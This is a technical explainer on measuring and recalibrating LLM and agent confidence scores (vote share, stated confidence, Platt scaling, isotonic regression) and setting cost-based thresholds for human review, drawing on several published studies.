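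For the vote share in the example, it would be enough to report the following results. There were 180 correct and 20 wrong answers. ROC-AUC was 0.743, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 0.86. Average precision, with "wrong" as the positive class, was 0.261, compared with 0.10 for a random score. The Brier score was 0.080, compared with 0.090 for a constant score.

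## Turning a raw score into a probability of being correct

In the 200-task example, a unanimous vote has a score of 1.0, but only 95% of unanimous answers are correct. Recalibration corrects such mismatches by fitting a mapping from the raw score to the probability of being correct. It leaves the model and its answers alone, and it needs only labelled runs:

1. Run the agent on tasks like those it will face in use, and record each score with its correctness label.
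2. Split the tasks at random into two parts, keeping all runs of a task in the same part.
3. Fit the mapping on the first part.
4. Apply it unchanged to the second part, and compare its ECE and Brier score there with those of the raw score and of a constant at the base rate.

If labels are scarce, cross-fitting makes better use of them. The analyst divides the tasks into five parts, fits the mapping on four, applies it to the fifth, and repeats until every task has a probability from a mapping fitted without its label. An analyst who fits both a score and the mapping needs separate data for each. Sun and colleagues kept 30% of their examples for testing and split the rest 75 to 25 between building a score and recalibrating it, so 1,000 examples became 300 for testing, 525 for building and 175 for recalibrating.

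### Four ways to fit the mapping

Platt scaling fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a·x + b))

Here x is either the raw score s or its log-odds, ln(s ÷ (1 − s)), and the software usually picks the a and b that make the observed labels most probable. *Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) puts the raw score into the curve, while *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) uses the log-odds. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of mappings on predictions from tabular data and images. The log-odds version was among the best overall, but the raw version made predictions worse on one large collection.

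Temperature scaling has a single number to fit, T:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z ÷ T)), where z = ln(s ÷ (1 − s))

A T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5 and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. With T = 2, for example, 0.90 becomes 0.75. But 0.5 stays at 0.5, so no value of T can move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If an agent states 90% on tasks that it gets right 30% of the time, temperature scaling can bring the score down to 50% at best. This limit probably explains why, in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of a score based on token probabilities only from 0.686 to 0.436 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Temperature scaling also does nothing for unanimous votes, because a score of 1 has infinite log-odds and stays at 1. Platt scaling on the raw vote share avoids both problems.

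Histogram binning sorts the scores into groups and replaces each score with the fraction correct in its group. Isotonic regression fits the best mapping from score to probability that never decreases. It starts with one group per score value and merges neighbouring groups when the one with the higher score has the lower fraction correct. If 9 of 10 answers at 80% confidence are correct but only 16 of 20 at 90%, it merges the two groups and gives both scores 25 ÷ 30 = 0.83.

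For a score with five values, such as a vote share from five runs, binning with one group per value is the natural choice, and isotonic regression helps if chance has put two groups in the wrong order. A score with many values has too few labels at each value to be binned this way. Platt scaling suits it when there are only dozens of labels, and isotonic regression is an option with hundreds. In nearly 2,000 experiments, none with language models, Berta and colleagues found that smooth curves gave better Brier scores than step functions such as binning. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) reports that binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling had ECEs within about 0.03 of each other, given fairly large training sets, while temperature scaling was generally ineffective.

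### Recalibrating the 200 tasks

The table applies binning and Platt scaling to the example's vote shares. The fourth column gives a 95% interval for the true fraction correct, calculated with the Wilson method, which works for small groups. The fifth column gives a correction for small groups.

| Vote share | Correct | Binning | 95% interval | Shrunk | Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 144 of 151 | 0.954 | 0.91 to 0.98 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
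| 4/5 | 24 of 29 | 0.828 | 0.65 to 0.92 | 0.838 | 0.842 |
| 3/5 | 12 of 20 | 0.600 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.660 | 0.589 |

Isotonic regression gives the same values as binning here, because the fractions already rise with the vote share. The fitted Platt curve is p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(6.58v − 3.59)), where v is the vote share.

After binning, the ECE on these 200 tasks is zero. This isn't evidence of good calibration on new tasks, because binning sets each group's score to its fraction correct, which would reduce even a random score's ECE to zero. New tasks of the same kind would have slightly different fractions. If the true rates are those in the table, a mapping from 200 labelled tasks will be off by about 0.027 on average, a modest improvement over 0.039 for the raw vote share.

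Khan and Misri compared calibration error on the data used to fit a mapping with the error on new data. They used 1,065 synthetic items, labelled by an LLM, for which a small classification model had chosen among listed options. They fitted a separate mapping for each of four groups of questions and averaged the expected calibration error (ECE) over the groups. The raw confidence had an average of 0.143. Binning and isotonic regression both reduced this to 0.000 on the items used for fitting. Under cross-fitting, where each item is scored with a mapping fitted on other items, the average was 0.059 for binning and 0.108 for isotonic regression.

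The weakest number in the example is the 0.60 for a 3/5 vote. It rests on 20 cases, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.78. Shrinkage makes such estimates steadier by pulling small groups towards the base rate:

shrunk value = (correct answers + m × base rate) ÷ (group size + m)

With m = 5, this is like adding five imaginary cases to each group, 4.5 of them correct. The 3/5 group moves from 0.60 to 16.5 ÷ 25 = 0.66, while the unanimous group, with 151 cases, hardly changes. The adjustment introduces a bias, but in a group of 20 it also reduces the effect of chance by a fifth. If the group's true rate is 0.75, the typical error falls from 0.097 to 0.083. For a group of this size, the adjustment reduces the typical error when the true rate is between about 0.57 and 0.98, and increases it outside that range.

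Shrinkage helps the smallest groups most. For example, a group of two cases, both wrong, has a raw value of 0 and a shrunk value of 4.5 ÷ 7 = 0.64. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, which had 25 items, cross-fitted isotonic regression gave every item a probability of exactly 0 or 1, which any automatic rule would treat as certainty. They recommend limiting outputs to between 0.02 and 0.98, or using temperature scaling for such groups.

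Shrinking towards the base rate can also give an absurd result for an empty group. In none of the 200 tasks did the most common of five answers have only two votes. The formula returns 0.90 for this group, well above the value for three votes. The Platt curve continues the trend and gives 0.28. This is an extrapolation, but it is far more sensible, so an analyst could shrink each group towards the curve instead of the base rate. Sending all 2/5 votes to a reviewer would be simpler.

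### Why recalibration can't improve the ranking

A strictly increasing mapping from score to probability keeps answers in the same order and leaves tied answers tied. The pair counts behind ROC-AUC therefore don't change, and the vote share's ROC-AUC stays at 0.743. Recalibrating this way can correct overconfidence, but it can't add information about which runs fail.

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares eight confidence scores for a small model, Gemma 2 2B, that mostly answered questions about short passages. The best score came from a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Platt scaling cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006 and left its ROC-AUC unchanged at 0.88. After scaling, all eight scores had an ECE of 0.020 or less, so their calibration differed little. But the model's stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of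 only 0.57, and no threshold on it could select a set of answers that were 90% correct. The classifier could select 85.5% of all answers at that accuracy.

The ranking can change if the mapping isn't strictly increasing. Merging the 4/5 and 3/5 groups, for instance, turns some correctly ordered pairs into ties and lowers the ROC-AUC in the example from 0.743 to 0.725. A Platt curve with a negative a reverses the whole ranking. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) reports one such fit, with a = −0.30, for a model that was right on 94% of a set of arithmetic problems. A negative slope usually means the score carries almost no information or the sample has too few errors, and the analyst should discard the fit.

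Fitting a separate mapping for each type of task can improve the ranking across types, because it uses the task type as extra information. In Khan and Misri's data, the model was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. Using a single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173, because the two groups needed opposite corrections. Using separate temperatures lowered it to 0.039. The same could happen with vote shares if an agent's work mixes multiple-choice questions with open ones, where chance agreement is much rarer.

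### How many labels it takes

Khan and Misri also limited the number of labelled items per group. To reduce the average ECE by more than 35%, temperature scaling needed 10 labels per group, Platt scaling 20, binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. But temperature scaling soon stopped improving, and Platt scaling was better from 40 labels per group upwards. With 320 labels per group, the average ECE was 0.046 for Platt scaling and 0.078 for temperature scaling.

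Ma and colleagues recalibrated token-probability scores on maths problems and found that 50 labels were often enough for a large improvement. They needed fewer labels on a hard set, where Llama 3.1 8B was right 35% of the time, than on an easier one, where it was right 82% of the time. They explain that a small random sample of easy problems contains few confident mistakes, which are needed to detect overconfidence. If an agent is right nine times in ten, 50 labels will include only about five errors, so expecting 50 to be enough is too optimistic for a reliable agent.

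If labelling takes much more time or money than running the agent, an operator can use vote shares to choose which tasks to label. Labelling 60 random tasks from the 3/5 group instead of 20 would narrow its interval from 0.39–0.78 to about 0.47–0.71, if the fraction correct were again 0.60. The fraction correct within each group is still a fair estimate, but to estimate the overall base rate, the operator must weight each group by its actual share of the agent's tasks.

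### When the tasks get harder

A mapping from one set of tasks gives probabilities that are too high on harder ones. If the new base rate is known, the analyst can correct for it using odds, which are the probability of being correct divided by the probability of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

When the base rate falls from 0.90 to 0.60, as on the harder tasks in the previous section, the base-rate odds fall from 9 to 1.5, so all odds fall to a sixth of their previous values. For 4/5 votes, the odds fall from 24 to 5, or 4.8, to 0.8, and the probability of being correct falls from 0.828 to 0.8 ÷ 1.8 = 0.444. The probability falls from 0.954 to 0.774 for unanimous votes and from 0.60 to 0.20 for 3/5 votes.

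Like the example in the previous section, the correction assumes that the distribution of vote shares has not changed among correct answers or among wrong ones. A 4/5 vote occurred on 13.3% of correct answers and 25% of wrong answers, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the base-rate odds by 0.133 ÷ 0.25 = 0.533. The odds of being correct are then 4.8 when the base-rate odds are 9, and 0.8 when they are 1.5. The factor stays at 0.533 if harder tasks make errors more common without changing these two percentages.

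The correction fails if harder tasks also change the kind of errors the agent makes. In the original data, 35% of wrong answers were unanimous. If the harder tasks lead the agent to the same wrong answer on every run, that share might rise to 60%. A unanimous answer would then have a 0.667 probability of being correct, not the 0.774 that the correction gives. Correct answers may also be unanimous less often.

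The new base rate also has to be estimated. If the agent gets 30 of 50 labelled tasks from the new work right, the base rate is roughly between 0.46 and 0.74, so the corrected value for a 4/5 vote could be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.60.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tested the correction on coding agents, using each agent's true base rate. The confidence came from a separate predictor that read the early steps of a run and forecast success or failure. Cao applied it to each of ten models after training it on the other nine. For forecasts of failure, average confidence was 0.106 above the actual failure rate before the correction and 0.042 above it afterwards. For forecasts of success, the gap barely changed, from 0.019 to 0.017. Some large errors remained, such as for GPT-5 mini, where forecasts of success were overconfident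 by 0.186 before the correction and 0.142 after it. A change in base rate therefore explained part of the problem, but the assumption behind the correction didn't hold for every agent.

Mappings can also transfer well in one direction and badly in the other. For Llama 3.1 8B, Ma and colleagues found that an isotonic mapping fitted to the easier maths problems lowered ECE on the harder ones by 0.209, whereas a mapping fitted to the harder problems raised ECE on the easier ones by 0.189. Moving a mapping between models was riskier. One fitted to Qwen3 4B raised Llama's ECE by 0.458 on the same set of problems.

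More elaborate calibrators also lose accuracy on new tasks, though some lose less. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) moved several from maths to factual questions. The paper's own method, which trains a separate confidence model, had an ECE of 0.104. A rival method, PostCal, had an ECE of 0.176, and two methods based on reinforcement learning had 0.354 and 0.483.

A random split can't reveal these problems, because both parts contain the same kinds of task. Holding out a whole family of tasks is a better test. When Khan and Misri held out each of seven datasets in turn, recalibration lowered the average ECE from 0.143 to 0.099, compared with 0.073 under random splitting, but it made calibration worse on two of the seven.

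### Using both scores at once

A second score can add the information that recalibration can't. Logistic regression extends Platt scaling to two inputs:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a₁·x₁ + a₂·x₂ + b))

Here x₁ might be the vote share and x₂ the log-odds of the stated confidence, so two answers with the same vote share can now receive different probabilities. To estimate the possible gain roughly, suppose the two scores in the example are unrelated among correct answers and also among wrong ones. Answers with a 4/5 vote share, which all received 0.828 before, would then receive 0.87 if their stated confidence is 95%, 0.76 if it is 85% and 0.44 if it is 70%.

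The real gain is likely to be smaller. A model that makes the same mistake on every run may also report high confidence each time, which would make the two scores partly redundant. Fitting both weights together accounts for this overlap, but it requires both scores for each answer, not just the totals for each score. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten cases of the rarer outcome per weight, so the 20 errors in the example are barely enough for two weights. A plain average of the two scores, which the next section covers, needs no fitting.

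*Agentic Confidence Calibration* used logistic regression on 48 features of an agent's run, such as how token probabilities changed from step to step. A penalty removed weights the data didn't support. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, temperature scaling cut the ECE of averaged token probabilities from 0.414 to 0.136 but left ROC-AUC at about 0.65, while the regression had an ECE of 0.102 and a ROC-AUC of 0.706. On a set of factual questions, the regression also had lower and steadier errors than neural networks with only 100 to 400 labelled runs.

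Combining scores doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues asked models to classify each text under ten paraphrased prompts and fitted a logistic regression to the ten confidence scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, PR-AUC for separating the two classes rose from 0.799 with a single stated confidence to 0.952 with the combined score on one dataset, but fell from 0.943 to 0.790 on another. A combined score should be used only if it outperforms the better single score on held-out tasks.

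### Choosing a threshold from costs

With a usable probability, the threshold follows from two costs. Accepting an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of an accepted error. Reviewing it costs one review, assuming that the reviewer catches any error. Accepting is cheaper when

p > 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an accepted error)

If an accepted error is as bad as ten reviews, the threshold is 0.90, as in the first section, and only unanimous answers in the example pass. If it is as bad as five, the threshold falls to 0.80, and answers with 4/5 votes also pass, at 0.828. The interval for that group runs from 0.65 to 0.92, so we can't tell from the data whether its true accuracy is above 0.80. If 0.828 is right, the choice between accepting and checking these answers matters little, because accepting one is on average as bad as 0.86 of a review,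 and checking it takes one review.

When reviewers miss some errors, review is less valuable and the threshold is lower. If they miss 30%, a review prevents 70% of the expected damage, so the threshold for errors that cost as much as ten reviews drops from 0.90 to 1 − 1 ÷ 7 = 0.86.

Some operators instead set a maximum error rate and search the labelled data for the lowest threshold that meets it. This tends to pick a threshold that meets the limit on that data partly by chance. Khan and Misri aimed for a 10% error rate using recalibrated scores. On held-out items, the error rate averaged 10.5% and exceeded the target in all ten random splits. Alves and Vermeersch set a threshold for 97% accuracy on a score computed only from the text of the question and answer, but accuracy on held-out answers was 94.2%, an error rate of 5.8% instead of the intended 3%.

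The cost rule avoids this search, but it works well only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose an error is as bad as ten reviews, and the operator keeps using the old value of 0.954 for unanimous votes after the base rate has fallen to 0.60. If vote shares are distributed as before among correct and wrong answers, the agent's next 200 tasks will include 124 unanimous answers, 28 of them wrong. Accepting those 124 and reviewing the other 76 is as bad as doing 356 reviews. The corrected value of 0.774 is below the threshold, so an operator using it would review all 200 answers.

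## Question answering, from chat models to reasoning models

Recalibration can correct a score's scale but usually not how it ranks answers, so an operator choosing between stated confidence and vote share should first check which one ranks answers better. Researchers have compared the two most thoroughly on single questions with short answers. On the chat models of 2023, vote share usually ranked answers better. On the reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested in 2026, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, stated confidence did better on average, and a combination of the two did better than either. The two studies also used different numbers of samples per score, so the change in models may not fully explain the different results.

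### The founding papers

Majority voting began as a way to get better answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted models to reason step by step, drew 40 samples per question and returned the most common final answer. They expected correct lines of reasoning to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones. With Google's PaLM model, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, rose from 56.5% with a single answer to 74.4% with voting.

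They also found that the share of samples agreeing with the majority answer was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and proposed using it to estimate uncertainty. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length, gave an accuracy of 74.1%. This was no better than plain counting, because the model assigned nearly equal probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

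Two months later, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow each arithmetic answer with a stated probability that it was correct. The training label for each answer was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 30% of one type right, every answer of that type was labelled 30%, even when the question was easy.

The model was trained to state its confidence on addition and subtraction questions, then tested on other arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below a given number, the stated confidence did better than both baselines, with a Brier score of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 0.374 for token probabilities and 0.341 for a constant chosen on the training questions. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, about the same as the constant (0.153) and worse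 than token probabilities (0.104).

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested whether models of up to 52 billion parameters can evaluate their own answers. It used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its answer being true. Larger models evaluated their answers better, but without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%.

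"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" found that showing a model five of its own samples before asking whether one of them was correct improved its judgement on short-answer tasks, though less on long answers such as code. The model could see how often each answer recurred, so the method already combined self-evaluation with agreement between samples, which is what voting measures. The researchers also tried having a model write a percentage to predict whether it could answer a question, but early experiments showed no major gains, and they trained a separate numerical output instead.

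By 2023 most widely used models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give replies that people prefer but can distort its token probabilities. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked five such models for an answer and the probability that it was correct, without training them further.

They compared the stated probability with the "label probability", which is in effect the vote share of ten samples. They also asked for four guesses, each with a probability, and kept the guess with the highest. The idea came from psychology, where considering alternatives makes people less overconfident. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

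| Model and questions | Vote share, ten samples | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Stated confidence has the lower ECE in every row, but the evidence on ranking is less clear. The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues report is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, not ROC-AUC, so it rises when a model answers more questions correctly, even if the ranking is no better. On this measure, GPT-4's vote share and single stated score were close on trivia (0.950 and 0.937) and science (0.820 and 0.843). On TruthfulQA, stated confidence scored much higher than vote share (0.622 against 0.462), perhaps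 because a model that has learned a misconception repeats it in most samples. For the older Claude 1, vote share scored higher on both trivia and science.

### Chat models: one stated score against five votes

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, made a broader comparison and measured ROC-AUC directly. They tested GPT-3, Vicuna 13B, LLaMA 2 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight sets of questions. Two sets were arithmetic word problems and two were commonsense questions, and the others covered dates, counting objects, professional law and business ethics. They compared five ways of asking for a confidence:

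- A plain prompt requested an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation.
- A chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning first.
- In self-probing, the model saw the question and its earlier answer in a new chat, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.
- A multi-step prompt asked for a confidence in each step of the reasoning, and the researchers multiplied these together.
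- A Top-K prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, asked for several guesses with a probability for each.

Under the plain prompt, most stated confidences lay between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating how people talk about confidence. Averaged over the eight sets, the plain prompt gave these results:

| Model | ECE | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
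| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

The first two models' scores ranked answers barely better than chance. GPT-4's average covers a wide range, from 0.52 on counting objects to 0.81 on GSM8K. Telling the model in the prompt that it was "a confident GPT" or "a cautious GPT" made little difference to either metric.

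Step-by-step reasoning improved calibration without making stated confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80% and cut its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but ROC-AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. ECE fell because accuracy rose towards the stated confidences, which stayed between 80% and 100%. With the same prompt, GPT-4 got 93.6% of the problems right and stated 100% confidence on every problem. Its ECE was only 0.064, but its constant score couldn't distinguish correct answers from errors.

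Xiong and colleagues sampled five step-by-step answers per question from GPT-3.5 to compute the voting score. The table compares this score's ROC-AUC with that of a single stated confidence under two of the prompts.

| Questions | One stated score, step-by-step | One stated score, Top-K | Vote share, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.585 | 0.927 |
| Dates | 0.574 | 0.742 | 0.668 |
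| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 0.598 | 0.613 | 0.608 |
| Professional law | 0.522 | 0.589 | 0.656 |
| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.733 | 0.790 |
| Average | 0.564 | 0.652 | 0.730 |

The vote share beat the step-by-step stated score on all five datasets, by widely varying margins. On GSM8K, where wrong calculations can end in many different numbers, it separated right from wrong answers well. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, the gain was only 0.01. With two possible answers, at least three of five samples must agree even if the model is guessing.

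The Top-K prompt beat voting on dates and, very slightly, on StrategyQA, but it also changed the answers. The prompt forbids any explanation, and GPT-3.5 got only 23% of the GSM8K problems right with it, compared with 80% with step-by-step reasoning. The scores in the Top-K row are therefore based on a different set of answers from the other rows, and an operator would be unlikely to accept such a loss of accuracy for a better confidence score.

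Voting was better calibrated than the step-by-step stated score, with an average ECE of 0.187 compared with 0.250. The paper gives two averages for the Top-K prompt, 0.178 in one table and 0.246 in another, so it is unclear whether Top-K was better calibrated than voting.

This comparison gave voting five samples and stated confidence only one. Xiong and colleagues also tried using the confidence stated with each of the five samples, in a weighted vote:

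weighted vote = sum of confidences from runs that gave the answer ÷ sum of confidences from all runs

For GPT-3.5, the weights raised the average ROC-AUC from 0.730 to 0.745 and lowered ECE from 0.187 to 0.148. For GPT-4 with the Top-K prompt, the average ROC-AUC was 0.669 with or without the weights, but on GSM8K they cut its ROC-AUC from 0.844 to 0.410. The paper still recommends using both kinds of information, which is reasonable given the averages, but its results show that the method of combining them needs testing.

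### How long reasoning changes stated confidence

Chat models often answered at once or after a few lines of working. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether longer reasoning improves the confidence score a model states. They gave DeepSeek-R1-32B 270 factual and mathematical questions and controlled the length of its reasoning. They shortened the reasoning by cutting it off and requesting the answer, and lengthened it by appending the word "Wait", which made the model continue.

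With no reasoning, the stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.56. This rose to about 0.80 within 500 tokens of reasoning and reached 0.85 at around 3,400. On the factual questions, longer reasoning didn't improve accuracy, but it did improve how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones, so better answers don't fully explain the gain.

Podolak and Verma compared this with semantic entropy, a relative of the vote share that groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. Semantic entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.88 with ten short answers sampled without reasoning. When both methods used about 220 tokens per question, it ranked answers better than stated confidence, at 0.88 against 0.72, but the reasoned answers were right more often, at 55% against 37%.

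Their explanation is that the model has no ready measure of its own confidence, so it has to produce alternative answers first, either across several samples or within one chain of reasoning, and then summarise what it found as a number. To test this, they gave only the reasoning to GPT-4o mini and measured how uncertain it was about the final answer. That uncertainty score had a ROC-AUC of 0.841, almost equal to the 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence.

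The result shows that the written reasoning contains enough information to do about as well as the stated score, but the stated score may also depend on other information. The rank correlation between the two was 0.57, so they often differed on which answers were doubtful. The experiment covered only one model.

Del and colleagues had similar reasons to doubt that results from chat models would carry over to reasoning models. A single reasoning trace may already consider and discard several candidate answers, so further samples might add little. Confidence stated after such a search could overlap more with the vote share than it does in chat models, or complement it better. Subject matter might also make more difference, because developers train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a program can check, and most of that training is in mathematics.

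One experiment tested the effect of reasoning length on a single model, gpt-oss-20b, by comparing low and high reasoning effort at matched token budgets. In mathematics, physics and psychology, vote share was markedly weaker as a confidence score with long reasoning than with short. Stated confidence remained strong and improved with more samples.

### Three scores from the same samples

To compare the scores fairly, Del and colleagues calculated both from the same K samples. A random draw settles any tie for the majority answer. The stated average is, as in the bridge example, the mean confidence of the runs that gave that answer. A third score gives it and the vote share equal weight:

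combined score = ½ × vote share + ½ × stated average

Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times:

| Answer | Runs | Stated confidences |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 95% |
| 36 | 2 | 70%, 60% |
| 40 | 1 | 80% |

The majority answer is 42. Its vote share is 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625, and its average stated confidence is 455% ÷ 5 = 0.91. The combined score is (0.625 + 0.91) ÷ 2 = 0.77. The weighted vote that Xiong and colleagues used would give 455 ÷ 665 = 0.68 instead.

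The average stated confidence does not account for the three runs that disagreed. If a model states 90% every time, the average is 0.90 whether three of the eight runs agree or all of them do. The vote share has the opposite weakness, since it counts five low-confidence votes the same as five high-confidence ones.

With only two samples, the vote share is either 1 or 0.5. If both runs on this problem had given 42, with confidences of 95% and 90%, the combined score would be (1 + 0.925) ÷ 2 = 0.96. If one had given 42 at 95% and the other 36 at 70%, the vote share would be 0.5, and the combined score would be 0.73 if the draw selected 42 or 0.60 if it selected 36.

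A disagreement between two samples thus lowers the combined score by 0.25, as much as a drop of 50 percentage points in stated confidence. When a model's stated confidences span less than 50 points, every question with two matching answers ranks above every question with two different ones. Stated confidence then orders the questions within each group, which the vote share alone would leave tied. This probably helps explain why Del and colleagues found nearly the same ROC-AUC across a wide range of weights, with a clear loss only when nearly all the weight was on one score.

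### Results on three reasoning models

The experiment used three open models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, on 17 tasks. Three tasks were mathematical, eight covered science, engineering and related subjects such as health and economics, and six covered the humanities, law, business and other fields. Del and colleagues generated ten samples per question, then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of them at random and averaged the ROC-AUCs, so each figure estimates what an operator could expect from that number of samples. Each task has equal weight within its group.

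| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related | Humanities and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated average | 2 | 0.734 | 0.758 | 0.704 |
| Stated average | 5 | 0.797 | 0.779 | 0.723 |
| Stated average | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Vote share | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Vote share | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Vote share | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
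| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 5 | 0.868 | 0.815 | 0.764 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

The average stated confidence ranked answers better than the vote share in all three groups, at every number of samples. With two samples, the combined score did better than either score alone did with eight. Increasing the number of samples from two to eight improved the combined score's ranking performance by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 in the other groups. Del and colleagues recommend drawing two samples and combining the scores, because extra samples take a lot of compute.

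They also measured how similarly the two scores ranked the questions. The rank correlation was lowest with few samples and in mathematics, and combining the scores helped most in those cases. As the number of samples grew, the rankings became more alike and combining the scores helped less.

These results conflict less with those of Xiong and colleagues than they first appear to. Xiong and colleagues compared five votes with one stated score on chat models. In the same comparison on the reasoning models, votes still score higher in mathematics (0.761 against 0.713) and roughly tie with stated confidence in science (0.732 against 0.738) and the humanities group (0.693 against 0.685). Stated confidence is clearly ahead only when it is averaged over as many samples as the vote.

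But the models did change the result on GSM8K, which both studies used. Confidence based on five votes had a ROC-AUC of 0.927 with GPT-3.5 and an average of 0.682 with the three reasoning models. The ROC-AUC of a single stated confidence rose from 0.548 to 0.687. The reasoning models also got about 94% of the problems right on a single attempt, compared with 80% for GPT-3.5. Errors that differ from one sample to the next have probably become rare, so the model repeats a larger share of its remaining errors.

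This is clearest for Qwen3 on GSM8K, where eight votes had a ROC-AUC of 0.597, against 0.777 for the average stated confidence. If the votes were unanimous for nearly all its correct answers, a value of 0.597 implies that they were also unanimous for about four in five of its wrong answers.

### The exceptions: AIME and law

Del and colleagues write that the vote share doesn't overtake stated confidence with up to eight samples, which is true of the group averages but not of every task. With eight samples, the vote share was narrowly ahead in physics and engineering, and clearly ahead in law (0.668 against 0.594) and on AIME, a mathematics competition (0.900 against 0.817).

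The AIME result is weak evidence because the set has only 60 problems. The majority answers of gpt-oss-20b were right on about 98% of them, which leaves roughly one error to rank. With eight samples, the reported standard deviation for that model's stated average was 0.139. This covers only the variation from sampling the model's answers, and a different set of 60 problems would add more.

The wording of the prompt also made stated confidence a weaker predictor of correctness. For their main results, Del and colleagues used a prompt that directs the model's attention to its feelings of certainty or doubt. In a separate comparison on the mathematical tasks, stated confidence had a ROC-AUC of 0.694 with that wording and 0.732 with a plain request for a number. They report that simpler wording improved stated confidence substantially on AIME.

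AIME is a small set, but it supplies a third of the mathematics average. Without it, the average stated confidence from eight samples reaches about 0.81 and the vote share about 0.74, so the vote share falls further behind. The combined score from two samples is then about 0.82, roughly the same as the average stated confidence from eight. The combined score is still the better choice because it needs a quarter of the samples, but its large lead in the mathematics column comes mostly from AIME.

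Law is a more serious exception. It has 1,101 questions, and the models got about half of them wrong, so there were plenty of errors to detect. Votes beat stated confidence with two, five and eight samples, and with eight they did so for all three models. Averaging raised the score for stated confidence only from 0.574 with one sample to 0.594 with eight. The combined score reached 0.681, slightly better than votes alone.

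GPT-3.5's stated confidence was also poor at separating correct from incorrect answers to professional law questions. Xiong and colleagues separated them better by counting votes across repeated samples. Neither study establishes why. An operator has good reason to pay for repeated samples, at least on legal questions, but with a ROC-AUC below 0.7, many wrong answers still get high scores.

### What a ranking can't say about probability

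The figures from Del and colleagues don't measure calibration, because ROC-AUC depends only on how the scores rank the answers. The combined score is the average of a share of votes and a number that the model wrote, and nothing makes that average equal the chance of being right. The score of 0.77 in the worked example is therefore not a 77% probability. The same score could correspond to a much higher accuracy in mathematics, where the models were right on about 94% of GSM8K problems, than in law.

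The earlier ECE results can't fill this gap because they came from other models, and some of the best were due more to high accuracy than to informative confidence. An operator who needs probabilities would have to recalibrate the scores, preferably separately for each subject.

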